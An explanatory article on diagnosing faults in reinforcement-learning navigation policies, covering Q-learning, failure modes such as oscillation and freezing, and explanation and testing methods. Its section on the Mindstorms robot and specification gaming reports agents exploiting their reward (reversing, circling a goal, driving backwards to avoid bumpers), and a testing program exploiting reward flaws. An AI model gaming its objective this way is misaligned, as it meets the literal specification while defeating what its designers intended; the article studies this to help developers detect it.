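# Explaining trained robot navigation policies to debug undesirable behaviour in reinforcement learning

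## Background: how a robot learns to navigate by Q-learning and what it means to explain the result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In robot navigation, thousands of practice runs in a simulator produce a controller that steers a mobile robot past obstacles to a goal, often without a map. The designer writes the reward, but the rule that turns sensor readings into movements is learned in training and stored in the weights of a neural network. When a finished robot freezes in a doorway or circles a few metres short of its goal, the developer therefore has no line of code to inspect for the cause.

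Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the missing explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) argues that explanations are needed because training maximises a score that leaves out drawbacks that appear only in deployment and are hard or impossible to write as a formula. Knowing what drove a bad movement helps the developer of a navigation robot decide whether to change the reward, the training or the controller.

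### The navigation task

*ROVER* (2025) uses a typical small set-up built on the TurtleBot3, a cheap wheeled robot common in research. At each step the robot receives 24 laser range readings covering 180 degrees, plus the heading and distance to its goal. It drives at a constant forward speed and picks one of five turning speeds. The reward is the sum of a term for facing the goal, a penalty for coming near obstacles, and, at the end of the run, a large positive amount for success or a large negative one for failure.

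A camera can replace the laser. In *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023) gave a simulated TurtleBot2 the distance and angle to the goal, along with depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance. The robot had ten actions, which combined two forward speeds with five turning rates, and it could not stand still. Arrival earned 10 and a collision earned −10. For every other step, their better-performing reward function took the forward speed minus a fraction of the turning speed, multiplied the result by the cosine of the angle to the goal, and subtracted the top speed. The highest reward for such a step is zero, for driving straight at the goal at top speed, so any slower step is penalised. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) uses a simpler reward of 10 for arrival, −10 for a collision, and otherwise an amount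 proportional to the distance gained towards the goal. None of these formulas has a term that distinguishes people from other obstacles.

A few definitions make the task precise. The state is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. The policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action from what it senses. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run, from start to arrival, collision or time limit), with later rewards discounted:

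G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the value Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues used, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as the same reward now. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Strictly speaking, the robot receives an observation that contains only part of the state, a limitation called partial observability. A single laser scan does not measure speed, so a person walking towards the robot and a person walking away can produce identical readings. The scan also misses anything hidden behind a box. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the same difficulty in video games and gave their network the last four frames instead of one. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues likewise stacked four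 depth images. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, call their TurtleBot3 task partially observable but left out memory to keep the training simple.

The omission matters for debugging because a policy without memory must respond the same way to any two situations that its sensors cannot distinguish. Analysing the network cannot reveal how those situations differ, because that information was never in its input.

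### The Q-learning update

Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. In its original form it keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The target is the reward plus the discounted maximum. This estimate is based on slightly more information than the old entry because it includes one real reward. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the target.

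Suppose the robot has a wall ahead and its goal to the left, and the table value for turning left is 2.0. The robot turns left, gets closer to the goal and receives a reward of 0.5. In the new state, the table values are 4.0 for going straight, 3.0 for left and −1.0 for right. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.1. The old entry was 2.1 below the target, so with α at 0.1 it rises to 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.21. If the turn had instead ended in a collision with a reward of −10, the episode would have stopped, leaving no next state to add to the target. The target would have been −10, and the entry would have dropped to 2.0 + 0.1 × (−12.0) = 0.8.

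Repeated updates pass the value of a distant reward back to earlier states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates this with a row of three cells where stepping off the far end earns 1, γ is 0.9 and each update completely overwrites the old entry. After one episode, only the last cell has a value above zero, which is 1. After the second episode the middle cell has 0.9, and after the third the first cell has 0.81. A developer who finds 0.81 in the table cannot tell whether it comes from one large reward far away or several small ones nearby.

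During training, the robot must also try actions that look inferior, or it would never correct a wrong estimate. It usually does this through ε-greedy exploration, picking a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Q-learning's target uses the maximum value whatever the robot does next, so the algorithm estimates the value of acting greedily while the robot is still exploring. This makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning that it can learn from data that a different policy produced. If the estimates are stored in a table, they provably converge on the correct values as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

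### From the table to the Q-network

No robot can fill such a table. If 24 laser readings each take only ten levels, they already form 10²⁴ combinations. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a Q-network. It takes the observation as input and has one output per action, so a single pass yields all the Q-values at once, and after training the robot takes the action with the highest. (There are exceptions. The small network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with anticipatory reward in LSTM for Collision Avoidance* (2025) feeds a lottery in which higher Q-values have better odds, so the same observation can lead to different movements.)

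Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. Unlike correcting a table entry, which leaves the other entries unchanged, changing a weight shifts the Q-values of many situations at once, including some the robot has not visited. This can make learning unstable, so Q-networks rely on two remedies.

In experience replay, the program stores each transition (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a buffer and trains on random draws from it. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues kept 100,000 transitions and drew 32 at a time. Mnih and colleagues explain that without replay, the network's current values affect which samples it trains on next. If the network gives moving left the highest value, the samples come mostly from the left, and if moving right then becomes the highest, the samples shift to the right. This loop can end in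 a poor solution or in runaway values.

The training target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so each correction to the network also shifts the target. To keep the target more stable, programmers compute it with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which they update either occasionally or gradually to match the original.

Taking the maximum in the target also biases the estimates upwards, because the highest of several noisy estimates is probably too high. Double Q-networks reduce this bias by choosing the next action with one network and scoring it with the other. Dueling networks estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. *D3DWA* (2026) combines the two designs in a network that sets the weights and lookahead of a conventional motion planner instead of steering the robot directly. To explain a swerve in this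 system, a developer has to account for the planner as well as the network.

Q-learning does not require replay or a target network. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that suitable normalisation and regularisation inside the Q-network can make learning converge without either. They also note that convergence does not eliminate error in the Q-values. An output of 3.0 from a well-trained Q-network is therefore an estimate that may be wrong, even if the network ranks the actions correctly.

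### Why the weights do not explain the turn

The collision-avoidance network with the lottery is among the smallest in use. It has 11 inputs and three layers of 50 units, which gives about 5,700 weights, not counting the output layer. Remman and Lekkas's policy has about 110,000 weights, based on the layer sizes they give.

The number of weights makes such a network hard to explain, but the way they interact is a bigger problem. In the fully connected layers, each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and typically passes the sum on only if it is positive. The next layer then combines these outputs again. Whether a weight affects the robot's turn therefore depends on which units are active, and that changes from scene to scene. For example, a large weight on the left-hand laser reading might favour a right turn near a wall but have no effect in the open. The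 robot also chooses its turn by comparing Q-values. If left has a Q-value of 3.1 and right has 3.0, it goes left because of a difference of 0.1, which no single weight determines.

The network also lacks information a developer might want. Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it does not learn a model of how the world responds to an action. An ordinary Q-network predicts how much return to expect, but not the events that would produce it. It keeps no record of the training episodes that shaped it. The replay buffer holds some of them, but in the design of Mnih and colleagues new transitions overwrite the oldest, and the buffer is available after training only if someone saves it.

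Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues' best navigation policy reached the goal in 96.9% of test runs under training conditions, but in only 35.5% once they shifted the starting points and goals. The policy was a Rainbow network, an extended Q-network that estimates the spread of possible returns for each action as well as their average. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to recognise the way through its training room by sight and was not using the distance and angle to the goal, but they could not rule out that the inputs were inadequate. These two problems need different fixes, and choosing between them requires a method that measures how much the network relies on each input.

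### Kinds of explanation

One option is to avoid the opaque network from the start. Saulières calls a policy intrinsically explainable if its form makes it readable, as with a set of rules or a small decision tree. *How much informative is your XAI?* (2023) describes a robot whose policy is a decision tree grown directly by reinforcement learning. The tree has eight input features and twelve actions, with the actions' Q-values stored in its leaves, and one can follow its branches to see what the robot will do. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) insert a layer of behaviour patterns between the processed laser data and the motor command. The parts on either side of that layer are still neural networks, so the policy is readable only at that layer.

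Post-hoc methods explain a policy that nobody designed to be readable. They suit a developer whose trained network has a fault, because training a readable replacement would produce a different policy, quite possibly with different faults. However, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the policy and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. The form of an explanation doesn't determine whether it is post-hoc. For example, a decision tree can be the policy itself or a surrogate trained afterwards to imitate a network.

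Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why the robot turned right at this doorway. A global explanation describes the policy over many situations, such as whether it passes people on the right wherever there is room. Saulières adds an intermediate scope, a particular sequence of interactions between robot and environment. Circling calls for an explanation of a sequence, because each turn can look reasonable on its own.

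### Policies trained by other algorithms

Much of the research on explaining navigation concerns policies that are not Q-networks. Remman and Lekkas explain one trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), and *Immersive Explainability* (2025), which displays explanations of a robot's decisions in virtual reality, uses a related method called TD3. The main reason is that many designers want the robot to choose any speed within a range, whereas a deep Q-network is restricted to a discrete set of actions because it has to compute a value for each one (*Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots*, 2025). Gallici and colleagues call proximal policy optimisation (PPO) the de facto choice of practitioners in reinforcement learning generally.

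PPO trains a network that directly outputs actions or their probabilities. It learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, and it limits how far each update can change that policy. SAC trains an actor, which picks the action, and critics, which estimate Q-values. It learns from stored experience and rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its behaviour. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses both algorithms to train robots. Its SAC critic consists of two Q-networks, and the lower of their estimates serves as the target.

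What carries over to a Q-network depends on what an explanation method has to read.

| Explanation method | What it has to read | Q-network | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Inputs and outputs, sometimes the network's gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Inputs and the resulting action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate policy | A record of observations and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
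| Comparing the Q-values of rival actions | A value for each action | Yes | No: the usual critic rates situations, not actions | From the critics only |
| Reward decomposition | A separate Q-value for each part of the reward | Only with separate Q-values learned in training | Not from the usual critic | Only with critics split in training |

Methods that need only an input and the resulting action are model-agnostic. Remman and Lekkas describe their method this way. It searches for a changed laser scan that moves the robot's speed and turning rate into a range the user has chosen. The method also works on a Q-network with five turning speeds, where it would search for a scan that gives a chosen action the highest Q-value. However, results from a SAC policy don't show how a Q-network trained on the same task would behave.

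A Q-network has an advantage in the bottom two rows of the table. Its Q-values select the action, so a developer who compares them is comparing the values that determined the robot's turn. SAC's critics guide the actor during training but do not choose the trained robot's actions. The actor may pick an action that the critics rate below another, and then their values do not explain what the robot did.

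## What goes wrong in trained navigation policies, and why the score does not give the cause

Developers usually score a navigation policy by its success rate, the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its goal. A run counts as a failure whether the robot crashes or hesitates in a doorway indefinitely, and as a success even if the robot forces people against a wall on its way to the goal.

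*NavWAM* (2026) shows that the number of failures does not indicate how a method fails. The study tested three navigation methods on a real robot, using the same 24 pairs of starting point and goal, and classified the failures from video. NWM failed 20 times, 13 by drifting away from the goal and 7 by collision. OmniVLA failed only 10 times, but 7 of those failures were also collisions.

### The recurring faults

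Collision is the easiest fault to detect, and crowds make it more common. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a policy that combined planning with learning against the standard planner in ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. Both did worse with more pedestrians. The standard planner failed by freezing when it found no feasible path, while the partly learned policy failed by colliding.

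Learned policies also freeze. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a robot in a crowd may stop or creep along because most of the available actions look risky. A stopped robot can block people. One method in the survey predicts where pedestrians will walk and marks the zones where the robot would probably freeze or obstruct them, so that the robot can adjust its speed in time. Blocking a person involves no contact, so a reward that penalises only collisions does not penalise it.

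In left-right oscillation, the robot repeatedly turns one way and then back. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), on navigation in dense crowds, counts endless oscillation as freezing because the robot makes no progress in either case. *SocialGrid* (2026), a benchmark for simulated agents, instead has one label for turning left and right on the spot, another for standing idle and several for going back and forth over the same ground.

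A robot can oscillate and still reach its goal. *NavRep* (2020) tested its policy on a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, in a space with people and obstacles. The robot reached every goal, a success rate of 100%, but it moved jerkily, wavered at the entrance to narrow gaps and spent several seconds oscillating in front of an obstacle before passing it.

A circling robot covers more ground, going round a room or its goal and repeatedly returning to places it has already visited. A fixed turning preference is harder to notice because each turn may be safe. Remman and Lekkas's TurtleBot3 policy, which prefers left turns, commanded a turn at 42% of the maximum rate when the robot had a wall on either side and the goal straight ahead.

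### The Mindstorms robot that reversed

In an early case of a navigation reward going wrong, as usually told, a robot built from Lego Mindstorms, a programmable toy kit, earned reward for staying on a path and learned to collect it by moving back and forth on a straight stretch. The original source is Vamplew (2004), *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, which examines whether the kits are suitable for teaching. Vamplew trained the robot on two tasks, running the learning algorithm on board, and discussed why the results differed. The algorithm was Sarsa, which is closely related to Q-learning but computes its target from the value of the action the robot actually takes next instead of the maximum action value.

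An entry credited to Vamplew in the online list *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the behaviour more exactly. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path forward round a curve. Since it had no reverse action, each turn presumably shifted it slightly backwards.

The robot earned reward for staying on the track but none for progress along it, so reversing on the straight was a good way to earn reward without risking a curve. Anyone watching would have seen left-right oscillation and might have suspected a faulty motor or too little training.

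*Specification Gaming Examples* defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) had collected about 60 examples from robots, games and simulations. In one example, which the list dates to 1998, a program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to circle the goal. In another, a hobbyist rewarded a Roomba vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

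### Sorting 125 failures

Ye, Batra and colleagues studied failures more systematically in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (2021). Their simulated robot had at most 500 steps to find an object of a given type, such as a chair, in a home it had never seen and stop within a metre of it. They trained a policy with memory using PPO, rather than a Q-network. The reward combined a tiny penalty for each step with bonuses for success and for visiting new parts of the home, which they divided into cells 2.5 metres across.

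The robot failed in 125 of 300 test runs, even though it received correct labels for the objects in view. The researchers sorted these failures into categories by hand, then wrote numerical rules that matched their categories more than 80% of the time.

| Failure mode | What the robot did | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Kept hitting the same piece of debris | More than 50 collisions before visiting two new cells |
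| Loop | Went over the same places again | More than 250 steps, fewer than 50 collisions, and a large share of the run spent in the same cells |
| Detection | Had the goal in view but did not notice or reach it | Goal filled between 2% and 10% of the view at most |
| Commitment | Approached the goal, then passed it | Goal close by and filling over 10% of the view within the first 200 steps |
| Last mile | Got stuck near the goal | Goal in view and less than a metre away when the robot stopped |
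| Open | Explored an open area without objects | More than 10 cells visited and fewer than 10 collisions |
| Quit | Stopped early with nothing in the way | Fewer than 250 steps, and no other rule applies |
| Explore | Searched steadily without finding the goal | No other mode applies |

Two further labels covered defects in the simulated homes, such as a goal visible through a crack in a wall.

The labels record what the robot did, but Ye and colleagues point out that they don't explain why. They suspected that the bonus for new areas caused the commitment failures, since a robot that stops at the goal gives up any further bonuses. They therefore trained another version, using only the success reward in the final stage of training. Commitment failures became rare, but this version still failed in 151 of 300 runs, and quitting early became the main fault.

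The researchers traced the quitting to the network's estimates of future reward, which sometimes fell below zero on difficult runs and led the robot to stop. Without a step penalty, the true value could never be negative, so those estimates were wrong. Changing the reward had removed one fault and exposed another with a different cause.

The looping was harder to fix. Ye and colleagues thought the robot was forgetting where it had been, and they found that the network's memory held almost no information about how long the robot had spent in its current location. They then trained the network to recall its past actions as an extra task, but performance did not change.

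### Possible causes

A wrong reward can make undesirable behaviour the best available option, as it did for the Mindstorms robot. Designers often choose a reward by trial and error, as Remman and Lekkas did. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues note that few studies analyse how the reward function affects behaviour. A missing term can be as harmful as a wrong one. *Dynamically Feasible Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy for Robot Navigation* (2020) compares policies trained with and without one positive reward term. Without it, the robot mostly tried to avoid obstacles by passing in front of them, and usually collided.

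Sometimes the robot's observation lacks information that the robot needs. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) gives an example, though with a hand-written rule instead of a trained network. At each step, the rule picked whichever of several candidate points was closest to the goal and steered towards that point. The points moved as the robot moved, and the rule had no memory of its previous choice. In one test, it switched between types of candidate 55 times and took 143 steps, while a learned policy switched 10 times and took 98 steps on a path of similar length. In another test, the robot turned back and forth until it ran into an obstacle.

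The network's Q-values may be wrong even when the reward is sound and the observation is sufficient. Taking the maximum biases them upward, and errors can persist in situations that were rare in training because those get few corrections.

Too little exploration leaves good actions untried. Suppose a detour requires four particular turns in a row, none of which the current policy would choose. With five actions and ε at 0.1, the robot takes each of those turns with a probability of 0.02, so it makes all four in about one in six million attempts (0.02⁴).

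A policy may also overfit to its training map, learning what works in one set of rooms instead of how to navigate in general. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues suspected this of their own policy.

Differences between the simulator and the real world cause faults that no simulated test will show. *NavRep* partly attributes the oscillation of its Pepper robot to inertia and sensor noise, which the simulator did not include. A heavy robot keeps turning for a moment after the command ends, overshoots and has to turn back. Commands that the robot cannot physically follow can have a similar effect. *Dynamically Feasible Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy for Robot Navigation* reports turning commands that exceeded the robot's physical limits 61% of the time and made its motion jerky and oscillatory.

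Ye and colleagues produced such a mismatch in a simulator. When they replaced the correct object labels with another network's flickering predictions, their robot began to alternate between turns, and its success rate fell from 58.0% to 30.8%.

### One symptom, three causes

As an example, a robot can drive forward or turn left or right on the spot. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot stands in front of a wall with the goal on the other side, and it alternates between turning left and right until time runs out. At least three causes could produce this behaviour.

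**A wrong reward.** Suppose the robot also earns 0.5 for every turn that brings it closer to facing the goal, and loses nothing for turning away. By turning away and back, it earns 0.5 every second step. Counted from a turn towards the goal, its return is

0.5 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25

Driving round the wall gives the robot a discounted arrival reward of less than 10, plus a few of the same bonuses. The Q-values can be entirely correct here, and more training will only make the robot oscillate more reliably. The developer has to change the reward, for example by making the penalty for turning away equal to the bonus for turning back.

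Even with a sound reward, a robot can get stuck because it lacks information. Suppose it has no memory and its laser covers only the area in front. Facing a wall, it turns left to find a way round. Its new scan is identical to the one it would get on leaving a dead end, where the correct move is to turn right. Dead ends were more common in training, so turning right has the higher Q-value. The robot turns back to the wall, receives the original scan and turns left again.

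The same observation requires different actions in the two situations, so no Q-values can be right for both. Changing the reward would not help. The robot needs more information, for example from a stack of recent scans or a network with memory.

**Wrong Q-values.** Finally, suppose the reward and the observation are adequate. When the robot faces the wall, its Q-values are 3.1 for turning left and 3.0 for turning right. After it turns left, they are 3.1 for turning back and 3.0 for continuing left. The 3.0 values are correct, because those turns start a route round the wall. The 3.1 values are slightly too high, so the robot keeps choosing those turns and stays in the loop.

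Q-learning corrects this error slowly because each inflated value is used to calculate the target for the other. Turning earns no reward, so the target for the first left turn is 0.99 × 3.1 = 3.069, only 0.031 below the current estimate. If the values were stored in a table and the learning rate were 0.1, each update would lower them by about 0.1%. The robot would need about 33 more visits to each heading before the values fell below 3.0 and it drove round the wall.

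The fix is therefore more training in front of walls, which would not help if the cause were a bad reward or a lack of memory. The developer may never have seen the loop during training, because random exploratory actions would have knocked the robot out of it.

The behaviour looks the same on video whatever the cause, and the success rate at this wall is zero in every case. Logging the return would expose the bad reward, since the robot would collect about 25 on failed runs. But it would not distinguish missing information from wrong Q-values, because the robot receives no reward in either case. To tell those two apart, the developer has to find out what the network receives and what it computes from it. This is the central argument for explanation in debugging. *ACTER* (2024), which presents a method for explaining failures, calls understanding the reasons for them a necessary step.

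### Whether more testing and retraining would be enough

Developers can avoid a fault without knowing why a particular policy failed. For example, they can train ten policies from different random starting weights, test them all and keep one that does not oscillate. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) selected the best policy from a pool using verification, which checks mathematically whether a network can misbehave. Trials on a real robot confirmed that the policies verification flagged were flawed. Software can also adjust the numbers in a reward until a fault disappears.

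Adding a component that makes a fault less likely does not show what caused it either. *DenseCAvoid* gave a robot a program that predicts pedestrians' movements. When a person suddenly appeared 1 to 1.5 metres away, the robot froze or oscillated 5% of the time, far less than with the other methods tested.

Retraining is enough when the fault is an accident of one training run and the tests would reveal it if it came back. The wrong Q-values in front of the wall are an example. Another run will probably produce different errors, and placing the robot in front of various walls will show whether it still gets stuck. If the robot will work in a single warehouse with fixed shelves, its developer can reasonably stop after retraining and testing.

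A wrong reward, however, affects every new policy trained on it. A policy that passes the tests may not have learned to exploit the error yet, and could still do so with further training.

Missing information is even easier to hide. Suppose the developer makes the memoryless robot take a random action every twentieth step. It will eventually get past the end of the wall by chance, so the success rate will rise and the robot will no longer oscillate forever. But it still cannot tell a dead end from a way round, and it may get stuck again in a building with longer walls.

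Testing can also miss a fault. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 independent tests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. More runs will not reveal it if the tests never include the conditions that trigger it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a program to search for conditions in which a mobile robot's collision avoidance fails. They found the approach effective, but the tests could lack variety, and the program sometimes exploited flaws in its reward.

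Removing a symptom can create a fault elsewhere. To prevent strong oscillation, *DenseCAvoid* limited the robot's turning rate to 0.4 radians per second, so a quarter turn took about four seconds. As a result, every method it tested failed when a pedestrian suddenly appeared within a metre. A developer who measured only oscillation would have recorded the limit as an improvement.

Explanations can also mislead a developer. Ye and colleagues observed loops that forgetting could plausibly explain, and they had evidence for this explanation from inside the network. But the remedy it suggested, an extra training task, did not change the success rate. Either the explanation was wrong or the task did not provide the kind of memory the robot needed, and the success rate could not show which.

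## Finding the undesirable behaviour: summaries, clustering, search and verification

Ye and colleagues' 300 test runs of up to 500 steps each could contain 150,000 decisions. A developer cannot explain that many, so they first have to find the situations in which the policy does something wrong. Watching failed runs on video is enough if the fault is frequent and easy to see. Otherwise the developer can summarise what the policy does, group its runs by what the network computes, search for new runs that fail, or check mathematically whether a fault is possible.

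### Summaries in words

Hayes and Shah (2017) developed a method that answers questions such as "when do you turn left?" in plain language. The developer writes a list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the robot's situation, such as "there is a wall ahead". A program then records the robot's situations and actions. To answer the question, it collects every recorded situation in which the robot turned left and looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true in all of those situations and none of the others. It then puts that combination into a sentence.

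For example, suppose the predicates are "wall ahead", "goal to the left" and "free space to the right", and the robot turned left in all four combinations that include a wall ahead and in none of the others. The other two predicates make no difference, so the program drops them and returns the answer "I turn left when there is a wall ahead". A developer would expect the position of the goal or the free space to matter, so this answer exposes a fixed turning preference.

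The method requires only the action the robot takes in each situation. Hayes and Shah applied it to hand-written control logic, tabular reinforcement learning and a neural network that estimates Q-values.

The answers can only draw distinctions that the predicates capture. If the robot turns left for people but not for walls, and the only predicate is "obstacle ahead", that predicate cannot separate the cases where it turns left from those where it doesn't. The developer learns that a predicate is missing, but not which one. Another limitation, which Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, is that the answers concern only the next action, not what the agent does over a longer period. If a robot drives in circles, the developer might therefore get a list of reasonable rules for turning that doesn't explain the circling.

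### Policy graphs

A policy graph adds the sequence of events. Each node is a combination of predicates. Each arrow represents an action and the node it led to, and is labelled with how often this happened. Building the graph requires only a record of situations and actions, so the method works for any policy.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extended these graphs to describe what an agent appears to be aiming for. The developer proposes a "desire", which is a set of situations and the action the agent should take in them, such as driving forward when in a doorway. For each node, the program calculates the probability that the agent will eventually reach one of those situations and take that action. This probability is called the intention, although it is a statistic about observed behaviour.

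Suppose a robot facing a doorway enters it 80% of the time and otherwise leaves for good. Once in the doorway, it drives through half the time and returns to its earlier position the other half. If x is the intention in the doorway, the intention in front of it is 0.8x, so

x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8x

This gives x ≈ 0.83 in the doorway and about 0.67 in front of it. The developer also sets a threshold below which the program ignores an intention. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would attribute the intention of passing through only to a robot already in the doorway. A higher threshold makes these attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

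A developer can look for faults by checking where an expected intention is missing. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method on agents that play a cooking game in pairs. In one kitchen, an agent trained with PPO never delivered soup, although it often performed the other cooking steps the researchers had proposed. This may not have been a fault, because the kitchen favoured a division of labour in which one agent cooks and the other serves. The developer still has to judge whether the missing behaviour matters.

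Researchers can also look for bad behaviour directly. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They described each moment with 11 features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. Their list of desires included unsafe ones, such as passing a stop sign without braking. The results depend heavily on which features are available. For example, the recordings did not include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed that every light was red, and a car that correctly drove through a green light would count as having failed to stop.

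A low intention can also have more than one cause. In the doorway example, the robot might tend to turn away, or people might keep getting in its way. Montese (2026) acknowledges in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the measure mixes the agent's choices with what the environment allows, and is developing a second measure, the highest intention the agent could achieve if it chose every action with that aim. If this value were high and the actual intention low, the robot's choices would be the cause.

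Policy graphs can hide oscillation because they merge all the runs. Ten alternations between left and right in a single run add the same counts to the graph as one alternation in each of ten runs. The first may be a robot stuck in front of a wall, while the second may be ordinary steering. The developer has to check the individual runs to tell them apart.

### Clustering what the network computes

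Summaries and policy graphs depend on predicates that someone has to choose. Clustering avoids this by grouping stretches of behaviour according to the network's internal values. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, tried this on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is weak, so it often has to climb the left-hand hill first to gain speed. They used a policy trained with SAC, not a Q-network. The policy earned 100 for reaching the top and −1 for every other step, so a higher return meant a faster run.

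The researchers ran the policy from 100 combinations of position and speed. At each step, they recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the layer just before the final one. These 64 numbers give the step's position in the network's latent space, so each run traces a path through that space. An algorithm designed to keep nearby points together compressed the 64 dimensions to 13. Another cut each path wherever its direction changed sharply and grouped similar segments into 42 clusters. Without the compression there were only 17 clusters, and several of them mixed clearly different behaviours.

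Remman and Lekkas then examined the states in which the car has barely enough energy, or not quite enough, to go straight up the right-hand hill. Two runs that started in the same cluster both began by accelerating right. One car reached the top, but the other soon turned back to gain speed. This inconsistency suggested that the policy was wrong to accelerate the second car right at first. When they forced that car to accelerate left for the first step, its return rose from 17 to 22. In another run, the policy delayed accelerating right. Forcing it to accelerate right for the first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41.

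Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the changes saved five steps out of 83 and four out of 63. The evidence comes from two starting states, with actions chosen by hand, and does not show whether the changes would help in neighbouring states. The researchers acknowledge that knowledge of the task could have been enough to find the weak spots in such a simple problem. They could also plot every run on a chart of position against speed, which is impossible for a robot with 24 laser readings.

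The last hidden layer of a Q-network could provide the same kind of data. However, this use of clustering reveals inconsistent behaviour, so it can miss faults that are consistent. For example, a robot that turns left at every wall could produce a cluster in which nothing looks unusual.

### Searching for failing episodes

The methods so far describe runs the developer already has. If none of those runs contains the fault, the developer needs new ones that do, and random testing is an inefficient way to find them.

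Data from training can help testers find conditions in which the trained policy fails. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, collected the starting conditions of training runs and trained a classifier to predict which ones lead to failure. In one of their three tasks, parking a car, the conditions were the car's position and heading, the target space and the spaces already taken. Their program altered these conditions to raise the predicted chance of failure, and ran the policy only on those with the highest predicted chance. Across the three tasks, it found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many conditions at random and picked from those. The predictions are imperfect because some training failures come from early versions of the policy, and later training may have removed their causes.

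Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a search that directly uses Q-values. They tested it on two deep Q-learning agents. One was trained on Cart-Pole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and the other on a version of Mountain Car in which the left edge is dangerous. An episode counted as faulty if the cart left its track or the car crossed the left edge, regardless of its return.

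The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and alters candidates. It starts with episodes from random runs and favours those with any of three signs of trouble:

- a low return
- a high probability of a fault, as predicted by a classifier
- a small gap between the agent's preferred action and its second choice

To combine two episodes, the program finds a state in each with similar Q-values and swaps everything that follows. To alter an episode, it changes one state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and lets the agent continue from there. A swapped ending may be impossible in practice, so the program reruns the final episodes and discards those that the agent would not produce. These reruns are not exact. If the agent departs from the planned action, the program replaces its current observation with the one from the planned episode and tries again.

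The program treats two states as similar if, for every action a, their Q-values fall into the same interval of width d:

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. When d is 1, Q-values of 3.2 and 3.9 fall into the same interval, but 4.1 falls into the next one. In Cart-Pole, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups.

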